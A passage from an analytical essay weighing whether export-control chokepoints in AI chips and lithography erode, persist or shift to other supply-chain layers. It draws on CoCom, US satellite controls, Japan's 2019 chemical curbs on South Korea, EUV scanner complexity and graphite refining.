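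Clayton and colleagues show that all countries, including the hegemon, would be better off if coercion were impossible. States insulate themselves too much because each ignores the harm it does to others. The economists describe a "fragmentation doom loop" in which each country that leaves the shared system makes it less useful to the rest, giving them more reason to leave too.

The hegemon can avoid this result by limiting itself. If it can bind itself to take no more than a fifth of V, a firm in the example that uses its service keeps 80, more than the 70 it would earn under a ban, and the hegemon collects 20 instead of nothing. Clayton and colleagues suggest international bodies such as the World Trade Organization can help the hegemon do this, because their rules constrain the powerful states that set them up. But other governments have to believe the promise. The economists think Washington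 and Beijing have both become less committed to such rules, and that many countries are expanding their economic security policies in response.

American chip policy shows how hard it is for a government to promise convincingly that it will use a chokepoint sparingly. In April 2025 the Trump administration restricted sales to China of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier controls. By August it had allowed those sales again, reportedly in exchange for looser Chinese controls on minerals. Chatham House warns that such unpredictability gives even America's partners reason to be careful about relying on AI systems they do not control. Suppliers may therefore lose customers even in countries that have not been cut off.

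The model only partly fits AI hardware. Clayton and colleagues wanted to describe the medium run, in which firms can rearrange their purchases but a country cannot create a new financial system, so nobody in the model can build an alternative after a cut-off. Countries therefore insulate themselves only beforehand, because they fear coercion, whereas the usual erosion argument starts with an actual cut-off or threat. The model also leaves out building time. It assumes that every country has a home alternative that improves as soon as firms use it. In practice, a chip factory takes years to reach good yields, and no country has a home alternative to ASML's EUV scanners. Clayton and colleagues call complete separation an extreme outcome, and their more general version produces only a tendency towards it.

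In the model, the hegemon also wants concessions, so firms accept its terms and it never has to carry out its threat. US chip controls, by contrast, aim mainly to keep the chips out of China. A promise of restraint to China would defeat that purpose, but such a promise could still help the United States keep customers in Europe or South-East Asia.

### CoCom, 1949 to 1994

From 1949 to 1994, the United States and its allies ran an embargo on advanced technology through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). Its members, which came to include most NATO countries and Japan, agreed not to sell the Soviet bloc listed military and dual-use technology, such as computers, telecommunications systems and metalworking machinery.

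Soviet leaders understood their dependence early and spent heavily to escape it, but they never built an industry that could replace Western suppliers. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, an essay on CoCom's lessons for today's controls on China, puts most of the blame on the Soviet economy. Factory managers had to meet quotas, and adopting new technology made that harder. The armed forces could innovate, but little of their work spread to civilian industry. By the time Soviet engineers had copied a Western plant, Western companies had moved on to newer technology.

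Enforcement, by contrast, did wear out. During the détente of the 1970s, members granted themselves thousands of exceptions a year. In 1982 the CIA's deputy director said that intelligence operations had supplied about 75 per cent of the militarily significant Western technology in Soviet hands. In the best-known breach, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway sold the Soviet Union advanced milling machines, which a Leningrad shipyard used to make quieter submarine propellers. Toshiba had refused earlier requests but changed its mind when it learned that French firms were selling similar equipment.

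Estimates of CoCom's effect differ widely. The official who directed the US Defense Department's export controls estimated in 1978 that they had contributed to an American lead of two to five years in electronics. The department later calculated that Soviet acquisitions had cut the lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s. The two estimates conflict for the 1970s, and both come from a department with an interest in showing that controls mattered. Philip Hanson, who wrote the standard study of Soviet technology imports, concluded that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military development. *Hard Then, Harder Now* finds that the embargo's effect is hard to separate from that of Soviet inefficiency.

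Whatever the true figures, the Soviet Union narrowed the gap with Western countries largely by acquiring their technology, so it still needed them for the next generation. CoCom is therefore good evidence that embargoed technology gets through, but not that embargoes create rival suppliers.

Some writers argue that controls hurt American industry. CEPA's *H200*, a commentary from a Washington think tank, claims that tighter controls on machine tools after the propeller affair drove American toolmakers out of business and left the country dependent on foreign ones. But companies in Japan, Norway and France could already supply such equipment, as the affair itself showed, so the controls may have sent customers to these competitors but did not create them.

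### American satellites after 1999

Satellites are a more direct test, because the rules changed on a known date and capable European companies were ready to benefit. In 1996 a Chinese rocket failed while carrying a satellite built by the American company Loral. Loral and another American company, Hughes, which had lost a satellite in an earlier failure, allegedly helped China find the causes. Members of Congress feared that this help would improve Chinese missiles. In March 1999 Congress moved the licensing of satellite exports from the Commerce Department to the State Department, which applied its arms-trade rules (ITAR). According to the Los Angeles Times (2000), companies now needed thousands of separate licences. Three years after the change, the French company Alcatel Space began to advertise "ITAR-free" satellites.

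The American share of the satellite market fell, though reports differ on how far. An industry column in Via Satellite (2000) counted new contracts. Hoffner (2020), in *The Myth of “ITAR-Free”*, quotes manufacturing shares from a US government study. The Space Review and The Foreign Service Journal (2025) give shares of the commercial satellite market.

| Reported by | US share before | US share after |
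|---|---|---|
| Via Satellite (contracts) | 75% (1995–99) | 38% (January–July 2000) |
| Hoffner | 63% (1996–98) | 41% (2002–05) |
| The Space Review | 83% (average before 1999) | 50% |
| The Foreign Service Journal | 73% (1995) | 25% (2005) |

Hoffner doubts that the rules explain the fall. Manufacturers' revenue is counted in the year a satellite is launched, usually at least three years after it is ordered. Many satellites in the 1996–98 figure were therefore ordered in the early 1990s, when the same arms-trade rules applied. The government relaxed those rules only in 1996. The first ITAR-free satellite flew in April 2005, too late to have caused much of the decline. Meanwhile, the telecommunications bust had bankrupted American satellite operators such as Iridium and Globalstar.

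The contract figures are stronger evidence. They record orders when customers placed them, and they fell before the 2001 recession. But seven months is a short period in a market with few, large contracts, and the telecommunications industry was already in trouble. In the government study that Hoffner cites, companies also reported that licensing problems had lost them $2.35 billion in foreign sales between 2003 and 2006. That was equal to 17 per cent of the industry's foreign sales but only about 1 per cent of its total revenue. The losses seem real but too small to explain the whole decline.

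In two accounts of the US satellite industry, many buyers returned, which counts against the premise that buyers stay away. William Reinsch, a former head of US export administration, said in Via Satellite's *Recovering from ITAR Possibly Tough for U.S. Satellite Industry* (2011) that the lost market share was "permanently lost". But by Hoffner's figures the American share reached 69 per cent in 2013, higher than before the rules tightened, although satellites stayed under ITAR until November 2014. The Foreign Service Journal puts the recovery at only about 50 per cent and credits other policies on commercial space.

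The European alternative was also less independent than its makers had claimed. US investigators found that the most profitable ITAR-free satellite had contained controlled American parts, which some American suppliers had exported without the required licences. By 2013 Alcatel's successor, Thales Alenia Space, had abandoned the product line.

China became a leading space power despite the American satellite export controls aimed at it. But Pollpeter (2023) notes that China's space and missile programme had stressed self-reliance since 1956, so the 1999 law that imposed the controls cannot have started the effort. CSET's *Decoupling in Strategic Technologies* concludes that the controls delayed rivals and worked best while few countries could supply the technology. They lost most of their effect as satellites became an ordinary product. A chokepoint can therefore weaken over time even if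 nobody uses it, so supporters of the erosion view have to show that using it speeds up the weakening.

### Japan's chip chemicals, 2019 to 2023

On 1 July 2019 Japan announced that its companies would need a licence for each shipment of three chemicals to South Korea. The three were hydrogen fluoride, which chipmakers use to clean and etch wafers; photoresist, the light-sensitive coating on which they print circuits; and fluorinated polyimide, which is used in flexible displays. Japan cited national security, but the announcement followed a South Korean court ruling that Japanese companies must compensate Koreans for forced labour in the 1940s. By the end of August, suppliers and experts were warning in the Taipei Times (2019) that the curbs could erode Japan's own dominance. Japan eased the rule for photoresist that December and lifted the remaining curbs in 2023.

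Kim (2024), in *Responding to Semiconductor Supply Chain Disruptions*, compares South Korea's imports in the 18 months before and after the announcement.

| Chemical | Japan's share of imports before | Imports from Japan in July 2019 (earlier average = 100) | Japan's share in the next 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen fluoride | 42.8% | 17 | 10.9% |
| Fluorinated polyimide | 44.6% | 109 | 39.9% |
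| Photoresist | 93.6% | 192 | 93.8% |

Korean companies replaced most of their Japanese hydrogen fluoride, at first with supplies from China, Taiwan and domestic plants. They had almost no other suppliers of photoresist, so they stockpiled it. Imports from Belgium rose, but the supplier there belonged to the Japanese company JSR, and Kim leaves these purchases out of the shares. Makioka and Zhang (2024), in *The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade*, compare the restricted chemicals with other trade and find the same difference. They estimate that the controls cut Japan's hydrogen fluoride exports to South Korea by 96.8 per cent but had no such effect on the other two restricted chemicals.

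Kim explains the different responses largely by Japan's initial share, since buyers can switch if they have other suppliers but otherwise have to hoard. This fits photoresist, which came close to being a true chokepoint. It does not easily explain why Japan's share of polyimide changed so little, when it started at about the same level as its share of hydrogen fluoride.

Japan's licensing decisions may explain the difference. Morita Chemical, which sent more than 90 per cent of its hydrogen fluoride exports to South Korea, received no permits for six months, according to Asia Business Daily's *Japan Resumed Semiconductor Material Exports, but Korea's Market Share Recovery Remains Difficult*. Japan approved shipments of the other two chemicals sooner. The largest change in buying therefore followed an actual interruption, although Kim treats the episode as a threat that Japan never carried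 out. This makes the case weaker evidence that threats alone drive buyers away. Kim finds signs that Korean chipmakers stockpiled or replaced some Japanese materials that were never restricted, which suggests that fear alone had some effect.

With funding from Samsung, the Korean company Solbrain completed a plant in early 2020 and began mass-producing very pure liquid hydrogen fluoride. Its sales roughly doubled by 2022, according to Asia Business Daily's *Resolving Supply Uncertainty of Photoresists with 70% Dependency Rate*. Meanwhile, the Japanese producer Morita's annual profit fell by 90 per cent, and another Japanese producer, Stella Chemifa, reported an 88 per cent fall in quarterly operating profit. Asia Business Daily's *Japan Grants Additional Permission for Hydrogen Fluoride Exports* cites analysts who think such losses influenced Japan's decision to approve more shipments.

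Some buyers returned to Japanese suppliers after Japan lifted the controls. Japan supplied more than 40 per cent of South Korea's hydrogen fluoride imports in 2018, around 10 per cent from 2020 to 2022 and more than 20 per cent in 2023. Photoresist changed more slowly. Japan's share of imports fell from 88 per cent in 2019 to 77 per cent in 2022, and SemiMedia's *South Korea pushes semiconductor material self-sufficiency, but key gaps remain* (2025) puts it at 65 per cent in 2024. Three Japanese companies still held 97 per cent of the market for the photoresist that EUV lithography needs. After five years, Japan's position had weakened most in the older grades and hardly at all in the most advanced one.

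### Objections and replies

Critics of the first premise say that the targets did not need to be cut off to notice their dependence. China's national chip programmes date from 2014 and earlier. In 2015 it announced Made in China 2025, a plan to dominate advanced industries. CEPA's *Export Controls* describes the US export-control law that came three years later as a response to that plan. If China would have built its own industry anyway, American restraint would have gained nothing.

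Supporters reply that a government plan does not create willing customers. As long as Chinese companies could buy the best foreign chips and machines, they had little reason to risk production on a domestic product. Goldberg and colleagues found that decades of state support had not brought China to the frontier, while Triolo argues that restricted access since 2022 led to rapid substitution and coordinated investment. The dispute is therefore about whether Chinese substitution sped up after the controls, which the date of the first plan cannot settle. In the model by Clayton and colleagues, a government can also insulate itself before anyone threatens it, so an early programme could be a response to expected coercion. But if efforts made before and after a cut-off both count as confirmation, almost no evidence could count against the theory.

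Another objection is that buyers have cheaper options than paying for a new industry. They can stockpile, as Korean companies did with photoresist, or smuggle, which Ruggi calls the default response to a chokepoint. *Hard Then, Harder Now* cites an investigation that found $1 billion of Nvidia chips had been smuggled into China. Developers who can still get Nvidia chips have less reason to help Huawei improve its own, so a partly evaded embargo may preserve dependence better than a strictly enforced one. But stockpiles run out, and smugglers can't guarantee future supply. Buyers do pay for security when the premium is modest. A Korean trade professor told Asia Business Daily that companies had been paying 110 or 120 won for materials that would otherwise have cost 100.

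The Soviet experience is the best argument against the premise that guaranteed demand produces a working alternative. *Hard Then, Harder Now* replies that China is a different kind of target, because its companies face competition, sell to the world and absorb foreign technology well. It cites solar power, where China now accounts for 80 per cent of the world's cell exports. But China built that industry with Australian expertise and Californian venture capital, so its success is weaker evidence of what Chinese companies can do without foreign knowledge. South Korea is a closer parallel, and there the results depended on the product. Solbrain had a technology within reach and a leading chipmaker willing to finance and buy its output, but demand from the same chipmakers has not yet produced a Korean rival in EUV photoresist.

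Customers have returned to American satellites and, in part, to Japanese hydrogen fluoride. This counts against the last premise only if leverage rises with sales, which it doesn't have to. A Korean chipmaker that buys a fifth of its hydrogen fluoride from Japan because the price is good can turn to domestic producers if Japan stops selling. Japan has therefore regained revenue without regaining leverage, as long as the domestic plants stay open and their product stays qualified. If buyers switch back to the cheaper supplier until those plants close, as gallium plants outside China did, the old dependence returns.

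## The view that technological chokepoints last

After 2019 Japan lost much of its hydrogen fluoride business in South Korea but kept nearly all of the market for EUV photoresist. People who expect technological chokepoints to last think photoresist is the better comparison for AI hardware. They accept that a cut-off sends buyers looking for alternatives but doubt that willing buyers and public money can produce them when the technology is hard enough.

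People who hold this view give four reasons. First, the leading product keeps improving while challengers try to catch up. Second, much of the knowledge behind it is tacit, learned through practice and never fully written down, and is divided among many suppliers. Third, a country shut out of the market cannot practise with the newest technology. Fourth, money alone can rebuild a mineral refinery but not a lithography industry.

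*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019) similarly argued that modern weapon systems have become harder for rivals to copy because they are more complex, even though information now travels more easily. Its two cases were the British-German naval rivalry of 1890–1915 and China's attempts to imitate American stealth fighters.

### What a copied machine leaves out

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told ASML that it suspected one of the company's EUV scanners had reached China. ASML denied this, and nobody has published evidence for the suspicion. In *ASML’s Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China*, Gilli, Gilli and colleagues (2026) expect that Chinese engineers could learn a good deal from such a machine about individual parts, but much less about how to make the parts work together.

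An EUV scanner has more than 100,000 components from about 5,000 suppliers. Its laser strikes droplets of tin about 50,000 times a second to produce EUV light. The resulting heat and vibration must not disturb other parts, some of which have tolerances smaller than an atom. An engineer who copied one part perfectly would still not know how it behaves alongside the others, and no single employee of ASML or its suppliers knows this for every part.

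A working scanner also needs compatible materials and equipment. The photoresist must react to the right dose of light and release very little gas, because the gas would contaminate the mirrors. Tokyo Electron supplies essentially all the machines that apply and develop EUV photoresist. Another Japanese company, Lasertec, has a near-monopoly on tools that use EUV light to inspect masks, the plates that carry the circuit pattern. ASML also keeps about 10,000 support engineers in its customers' fabs. They train for nearly a year before they may work on a machine alone, and one reportedly prevented a breakdown after feeling a slight distortion in a cooling hose.

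Chinese toolmakers have had little chance to learn from customers in this way. SMEE, the oldest of them, has sold hardly any of the 90-nanometre scanners it first built in 2011, according to AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*.

Export controls prevent Chinese chipmakers from practising with EUV, but they encourage learning by giving those chipmakers a reason to try Chinese machines. Since the end of 2025, Beijing has also required expanding fabs to buy at least half of their equipment from Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. How much Chinese toolmakers learn will depend partly on the rest of the fab, because engineers cannot properly test an advanced scanner without advanced etching and measuring equipment, which the United States and its allies also restrict.

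### Camba's comparison of minerals and chips

In 2025 the United States tightened its chip controls and China restricted rare earths, before both agreed to a one-year pause. In *The Burn and the Choke*, Camba (2026) compares the two countries' leverage on five dimensions and concludes that, without the pause, China's would have run out while America's grew.

| Dimension | China's rare earths | American and allied chip technology |
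|---|---|---|
| Durability | A ban hurts most at first, then high prices attract new producers | Controls keep Chinese companies from learning the newest technology |
| Replaceability | Other countries have ore and known refining methods | US and allied companies control about 90% of chipmaking equipment |
| Precision | A ban also raises costs for China's own magnet makers | Rules can single out chips by their performance |
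| Feedback | Each use brings more public money to rival suppliers | Sales of permitted chips help pay for the next generation |
| Sustainability | Pollution and rising costs strain the industry at home | Large companies and investors can keep funding research |

The argument about money, in the table's second row, is that Western companies developed the main methods of separating rare earths, so a government that pays for new refineries can bring those methods back. But the contrast is less sharp than it appears in the table. Camba acknowledges that heavy rare earths such as dysprosium need more complex chemistry and will take longer. The difference may be between years and decades.

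Two of Camba's claims about chips also conflict. A strict ban denies China experience, but it also ends the sales that help pay for Nvidia's next generation of chips. Allowing those sales gives Chinese developers computing power. Camba proposes a two-tier system that bans sales of the newest chips but allows sales of older ones, to keep Chinese developers using American hardware and software. This works only if Chinese companies buy the older chips and Beijing lets them. In 2026 Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen to zero, so Chinese purchases were doing little to finance its research.

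Camba describes three possible futures. The West keeps its advantage in two of them. In the third, disunity among allies lets China recover, but Camba expects the recovery to be temporary. None of the three includes China building its own advanced chip industry, the outcome that people who expect chokepoints to weaken over time consider most important.

### How much of the market a chokepoint needs

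*How to Fight an Economic War* also considers advanced chip technology far harder to replace than refined rare earths. But it argues that a country gains this kind of leverage only from a near-monopoly, typically close to 90 per cent of the market. America buys only about 13 per cent of world imports, so an exporter that loses the American market can still sell to most of the world. In 2025 Brazil and China both sold less to the United States because of its tariffs, yet each set a record for total exports.

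If leverage requires a near-monopoly, a leader can lose its leverage while still far ahead. The essay advises Washington to diversify its rare-earth supply just enough to break China's monopoly, since replacing every Chinese product would cost too much. By the same reasoning, China can escape American pressure on chips if it can supply its own needs domestically, even if Nvidia still outsells it worldwide.

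### The arithmetic of a moving target

Suppose the leader's yearly output is G times the challenger's. Each year the leader's output grows by a factor g and the challenger's by a factor h. After t years the leader makes G × (g/h)^t times as much as the challenger. The two are equal when

t = ln G / ln(h/g),

where ln is the natural logarithm. If h is no larger than g, the challenger never reaches parity.

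Epoch AI's estimates for 2026 are 23 million H100-equivalents for Nvidia and 0.88 million for Huawei, so G, the ratio of the two, is about 26. H100-equivalents express the computing power of different accelerators as a number of Nvidia H100 chips. The growth factors below are illustrative, with g set at 2.5. The last column shows how long the challenger would take to reach the leader's present output, ln G / ln h.

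| Challenger's yearly growth (h) | Years to parity | Years to reach the leader's present output |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.7 | 2.0 |
| 3 | about 18 | 3.0 |
| 2.5 | never | 3.6 |

The time to parity almost quadruples when h, the challenger's growth factor, falls from 5 to 3. Modest disagreements about Chinese factories' output can therefore lead forecasters to opposite conclusions about whether the chokepoint will last. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire assumes generous growth in Huawei's production and still expects its output to fall from 4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 to 2 per cent in 2027. In that year h would be only half of g, and parity would move further away.

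Neither company is likely to grow at a steady rate. A small producer can double its output by opening one factory, but it cannot keep doubling for long. Some of Huawei's 2026 output also relies on stockpiled foreign memory, which Epoch AI expects to run out that year.

Relieving one shortage can also expose another. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to shrink from 73 times Huawei's supply in 2026 to 11 times in 2028, as Chinese memory makers expand. On its own, that would narrow the gap in computing power almost sevenfold. But over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory should grow from nearly 3 times to 9 times, so the gap would narrow only about twofold. The leader's growth can also slow if it runs short of packaging capacity or its customers cannot get electricity for new data centres.

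### Adequate chips and new techniques

A challenger that grows only as fast as the leader never catches up, but in 3.6 years it makes as much as the leader does today (last column of the table). If its customers need no more than that, they no longer depend on the leader, so the leader's growth protects its position only if customers' needs grow too.

McGuire reports that the computing power companies use to train a leading model has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018, but Chatham House argues that companies that only use AI may be content with smaller models. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Blablová and Rahman (2025) say they think Chinese developers can train frontier models on weaker domestic chips, but at a cost that leaves them at a substantial disadvantage for at least the rest of the decade. Chip controls are therefore better suited to raising the cost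 of frontier development than to keeping useful AI out of a country.

A challenger might also bypass the protected step. Gilli and colleagues consider this China's most rational strategy, because nobody has decades of experience with a new technique. Researchers at Tsinghua University are working on a particle accelerator that would produce EUV light without ASML's tin droplets. Even if they succeed, a scanner using this light source will still need mirrors, masks and photoresist of the same quality.

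Huawei is trying to avoid the need for finer printing. Its LogicFolding technique stacks layers of logic to fit more transistors into the same area. Epoch AI expects the first Huawei AI chip that uses it in 2030, two years after Nvidia is due to sell stacked chips made with a more advanced process. Because Nvidia can also stack logic, the technique will not close the gap by itself, but it may still give Chinese customers a chip that is good enough.

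### Leaks, bargains and lost sales

Chip controls can fail even if China never learns to make the chips. Camba cites a median estimate that smugglers brought 140,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and considers this too few to make up the shortfall. A larger leak occurred further up the supply chain, where McGuire reports that TSMC illicitly made nearly three million AI chip dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024, several times the number of accelerators that Huawei produced in 2025.

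Governments can also bargain the controls away, which is a serious problem for Camba's argument. When China threatened sweeping restrictions on rare earths in late 2025, Washington withdrew its newest export rule and began to ease sales of Nvidia chips. Earlier that year, a shortage of rare-earth magnets had closed a Ford factory within weeks, while chip controls take years to have their full effect. A government that cannot tolerate a brief shortage may give up the longer-lasting chokepoint to end it.

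The concession could be large. McGuire calculates that if Nvidia sold China three million H200 chips in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could match with a year of its own production until at least 2028 or 2029. Supporters of the durability view can reply that the chokepoint would survive such a sale, since China still could not make the chips and Washington could block further sales. But China could keep using the chips already delivered.

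Lost sales could also leave the leader less money for research, as Triolo argues. Before the controls, Nvidia earned 20 to 25 per cent of its revenue in China. So far, demand elsewhere has more than made up for lost Chinese sales. China's share of ASML's system sales fell from 41 per cent in 2024 to 33 per cent in 2025 and 20 per cent in 2026, yet in July 2026 ASML raised its revenue forecast for the year to €43–45 billion, according to Tom's Hardware. The loss would hurt more if the AI boom faded. Some of the money Chinese customers used to spend on Nvidia chips now goes to Huawei, which expected $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026.

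### Lasting control and delay

A chokepoint lasts if the target's needs keep outgrowing what it can make or buy elsewhere. If the target eventually meets those needs, the chokepoint has only delayed it. Lasting control and delay are easy to confuse when technology improves quickly. In the example with equal growth, the leader always makes 26 times as much as the challenger, yet the challenger reaches each level of output 3.6 years after the leader. The leader therefore keeps control over the frontier, but it controls any particular level of computing power only until the challenger reaches that level.

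Most independent forecasts imply a long delay before China can use its own EUV lithography for advanced chip production. AI Futures Project bases its estimate on ASML's history. Companies took 23 years from the first commercial EUV consortium in 1997 to 5-nanometre production at TSMC in 2020. If China's effort began in earnest between 2015 and 2021, the same interval would put comparable Chinese production in 2038–2044. Matching China's 2025 prototype to ASML's early demonstration machines gives 2037–2039.

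These forecasts rest on a single precedent. China could move faster because it knows which approach worked, has hired former ASML engineers and can use AI in its research. But analysts at the bank UBS also expect no viable Chinese alternative within a decade, according to The Next Web's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML’s top tool this decade*.

More optimistic dates usually refer to an easier milestone. According to a Reuters report cited by TrendForce (2025), the Chinese government wants working chips from its prototype by 2028, but sources consider 2030 more realistic. ASML shipped its first demonstration machines in 2006, but chipmakers did not use its EUV scanners in commercial production until 2019. A Chinese start-up also promises a commercial EUV light source in three to five years, but experts interviewed in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo,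 2026) regard such announcements partly as political signals.

Some defenders of chip controls would be satisfied with a much shorter delay. *2028* (2026), a policy paper by Anthropic, an American AI developer that competes with Chinese ones, argues for a lead of 12 to 24 months in AI models by 2028. Anthropic expects AI to transform economies and armed forces around then, so even a short lead would give democracies time to strengthen their defences and set rules for the technology. It also expects the lead to grow, because developers with more computing power can run more experiments and use better models to build the next ones.

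A large lead in chips can produce a much smaller lead in models. Anthropic estimates that American models are "at least several months" ahead of Chinese ones, although the gap in chip production is much larger. It attributes the smaller gap in models to smuggled chips, rented foreign data centres and distillation, in which developers train a model on the answers of a better one. The chokepoint in chipmaking could therefore last a decade without delaying Chinese AI as much as Anthropic wants.

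In ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, the political scientist Jeff Ding disputes the value of a short lead. Electricity took decades to change how armies worked, and Ding expects AI to spread slowly too, because organisations must change how they operate to benefit from it. If the main effects are ten or more years away, a lead of a year or two is worth less, and the risk that controls speed up China's own chip industry matters more.

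The pace probably differs between uses. Anthropic reports that Firefox's developers used one of its models to fix more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. An attacker could use such a model to search for the same flaws without major organisational changes, so even a few months' lead would be valuable in cybersecurity. In military logistics, where Ding expects slower change, a rival could catch up on models before either side had made much use of them.

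## The view that concentration moves to another layer

A third group of analysts expects that control will often pass to a new holder or a new layer, leaving buyers with no more independent sources than they had. The debate over whether chokepoints erode or last considers one layer at a time, but a buyer of AI hardware needs every layer at once. When packaging capacity grew in 2025, for example, accelerator companies could use it only until they ran short of memory. Packaging suppliers lost some bargaining power and memory suppliers gained it, but the accelerator companies remained as dependent on their suppliers as before.

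Akimitsu applies the argument to electricity. A country that replaces coal and gas with wind, solar and batteries needs less mined fuel but more refined minerals, which come from some of the most concentrated layers in the chain. The new dependence can still be less dangerous, because a cut-off takes longer to do harm. A gas plant stops when its fuel runs out, whereas a wind turbine keeps turning for years after its manufacturer loses access to rare earths.

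### Lithography since the 1970s

Leadership in lithography moved from the United States to Japan and then to the Netherlands, while the market became more concentrated. The 1980s figures are shares of world sales from Pieczulewski's *Benchmarking Semiconductor Lithography Equipment Development & Sourcing Practices Among Leading-Edge U.S. Manufacturers* (1995). Chuma and Aoshima's *Determinants of Microlithography Industry Leadership* covers 1995 to 2002. The 2011 figures are shares of machines shipped, from Silicon Semiconductor's *Can Nikon or Canon Ever Catch ASML in the Lithography Market?* The latest shares come from VerWey's *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (2024). The last column gives the concentration index (HHI) for the named firms only, so each value is a lower bound. A dash means the source gives no share.

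| Year | United States | Japan | Netherlands | HHI by firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | 62% | 38% | – | 1,630 |
| 1989 | 21% | 70% | 9% | 2,210 |
| 1995 | – | 74% | 14% | 3,060 |
| 2002 (first half) | – | 51% | 45% | 3,390 |
| 2011 | – | 43% | 57% | 4,250 |
| 2024 | – | about 10% | about 90% | 8,100 |

The sources define the market differently, so small changes in the table mean little, but the rise from 1,630 to 8,100 is too large for those differences to explain. The index counted by country rose only from about 5,290 to 5,420 between 1982 and 1989, even though Japan had replaced the United States as leader. American politicians worried that Japanese companies might withhold their best machines from American chipmakers or sell them to the Soviet bloc.

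In the mid-1970s two American companies, Perkin-Elmer and GCA, led the market, and Japanese chipmakers bought all their equipment from the United States. In 1980 GCA still had about 90 per cent of the market for steppers, which expose a wafer one small area at a time. Its Japanese customers found its steppers slow and unreliable. A former GCA executive recalled that the company knew this but assumed that a machine good enough for American chipmakers should be good enough for Japanese ones.

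Five Japanese electronics companies were meanwhile running a four-year research project with their government, at about $72 million a year. They ordered prototype machines from Nikon and Canon. The payment covered only a fifth to a quarter of Canon's development costs, but Pieczulewski considers the specifications far more valuable than the money because they showed Nikon and Canon what five large customers wanted. Those customers then grew quickly and took at least 90 per cent of the market for one generation of memory chips. By 1985 Nikon had caught up with GCA in steppers. Nobody had cut Japan off, so poor service and growing local demand contributed more to this shift than fear of a chokepoint did.

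Japan's lead in lithography shrank in the late 1990s, when its chipmakers also lost ground. ASML bought its lenses from Zeiss and its moving stages from Philips, its former parent, and many people in the industry credited this outsourcing for ASML's success. Chuma and Aoshima instead argue that lithography had come to depend more on science, which put Nikon and Canon at a disadvantage because they did most of their research in-house. Better measuring techniques had also erased the two companies' lead in lenses.

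American policy played a larger part in making ASML the only supplier of EUV machines. US government laboratories did much of the early research, and in 1997 a consortium led by Intel took over the funding. Washington feared Japanese dominance and stopped the consortium from licensing the technology to Japanese toolmakers. The consortium admitted ASML in 1999, after the company promised to build an American factory and buy 55 per cent of the components for its EUV machines from US suppliers. In 2001 ASML bought the last American lithography company.

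EUV then took far longer and cost far more than planned. Toolmakers quoted $15–20 million per machine in 2001, but ASML's first preproduction system cost $120 million in 2010. Canon gave up by 2009 and Nikon in 2011, while ASML secured $6 billion from Intel, Samsung and TSMC. The consortium's former head later wrote that excluding Japanese companies had prevented robust competition. Canon and Nikon might have dropped out anyway, since both had first backed other techniques, according to VerWey. Even so, an effort to avoid dependence on Japan helped make every advanced chipmaker dependent on one Dutch company.

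### American control over Dutch machines

The American parts in ASML's machines did not at first allow the US government to block their sale to China. Under US rules at the time, a foreign machine bound for China needed an American licence if US-made parts made up more than a quarter of its value. After the Dutch government licensed the sale of an EUV machine to a Chinese customer, a US audit found that the American parts fell below this threshold, according to a Reuters report described in *US officials 'pressed' Dutch government over ASML sales to China* (2020). This is hard to reconcile with the promised 55 per cent, unless that figure referred to the number of components rather than their value. American officials therefore had to lobby against the sale, which they did from late 2018 to mid-2019, according to eeNews Europe's *US lobbied hard to deny China EUV lithography*. The Dutch government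 did not renew the licence.

Washington has since widened its legal claims. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) removed the American-content threshold for certain lithography machines, so that any American content could bring them under US control. A year later the Netherlands began to require its own licence for two older DUV models. ASML would then apply to the Dutch government instead of the American one, according to its *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024). The American rule thus stopped applying to those models once an ally had adopted a similar control.

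The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress, would put more pressure on allies by giving them 150 days to stop their companies from selling China the tools that American companies may not sell, and from maintaining such tools there. After that, the Commerce Department would have to impose American controls on the allies' equipment. The Dutch foreign ministry called such measures "unacceptable between partners", as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*. One possible legal basis for these controls is the light sources made by Cymer, a Californian company that ASML bought to speed up its work on EUV. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) recommends this route only if diplomacy fails.

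For a Chinese chipmaker, one bloc has always controlled lithography. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands reportedly agreed in January 2023 to restrict sales of advanced lithography machines to China. Under such an agreement, even the three strong toolmakers of 2002 would have amounted to only one independent source for Chinese buyers.

### Synthetic graphite

Graphite forms one electrode of most lithium-ion batteries, including those that store electricity for power grids. Manufacturers can use mined graphite or make synthetic graphite by heating petroleum coke. Synthetic graphite needs no graphite mine, but it does little to reduce dependence on China. China mines 78 per cent of the world's graphite, by Akimitsu's figures, and refines 94 per cent of battery-grade graphite, both mined and synthetic, according to an International Energy Agency estimate reported by BOFIT (2026), a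 research institute of Finland's central bank. A battery maker that switches to synthetic graphite therefore no longer needs mining but still depends on refining, which is more concentrated in China.

IEA's *Outlook for key minerals* projects that new graphite mines in Madagascar and Mozambique will diversify mining, but that China will still supply around 80 per cent of battery-grade graphite in 2035. A company that wants to process graphite elsewhere also needs specialised equipment, which only a handful of suppliers outside China provide, according to IEA's *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment*. SCI's *Critical minerals supply chain worries go from risk to reality* reports that China has announced export controls on both battery-making equipment and graphite electrode materials. A buyer that replaces Chinese ore and refining could therefore still need Chinese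 equipment.

### The weakest-link rule

Suppose that each AI system takes one unit from every layer of the chain. In layer l, let Q_l be the total on offer and Q_lb the part that bloc b can stop. If bloc b refuses supply, the number of systems the buyer can still obtain is at most

the smallest value of (Q_l − Q_lb) across all layers.

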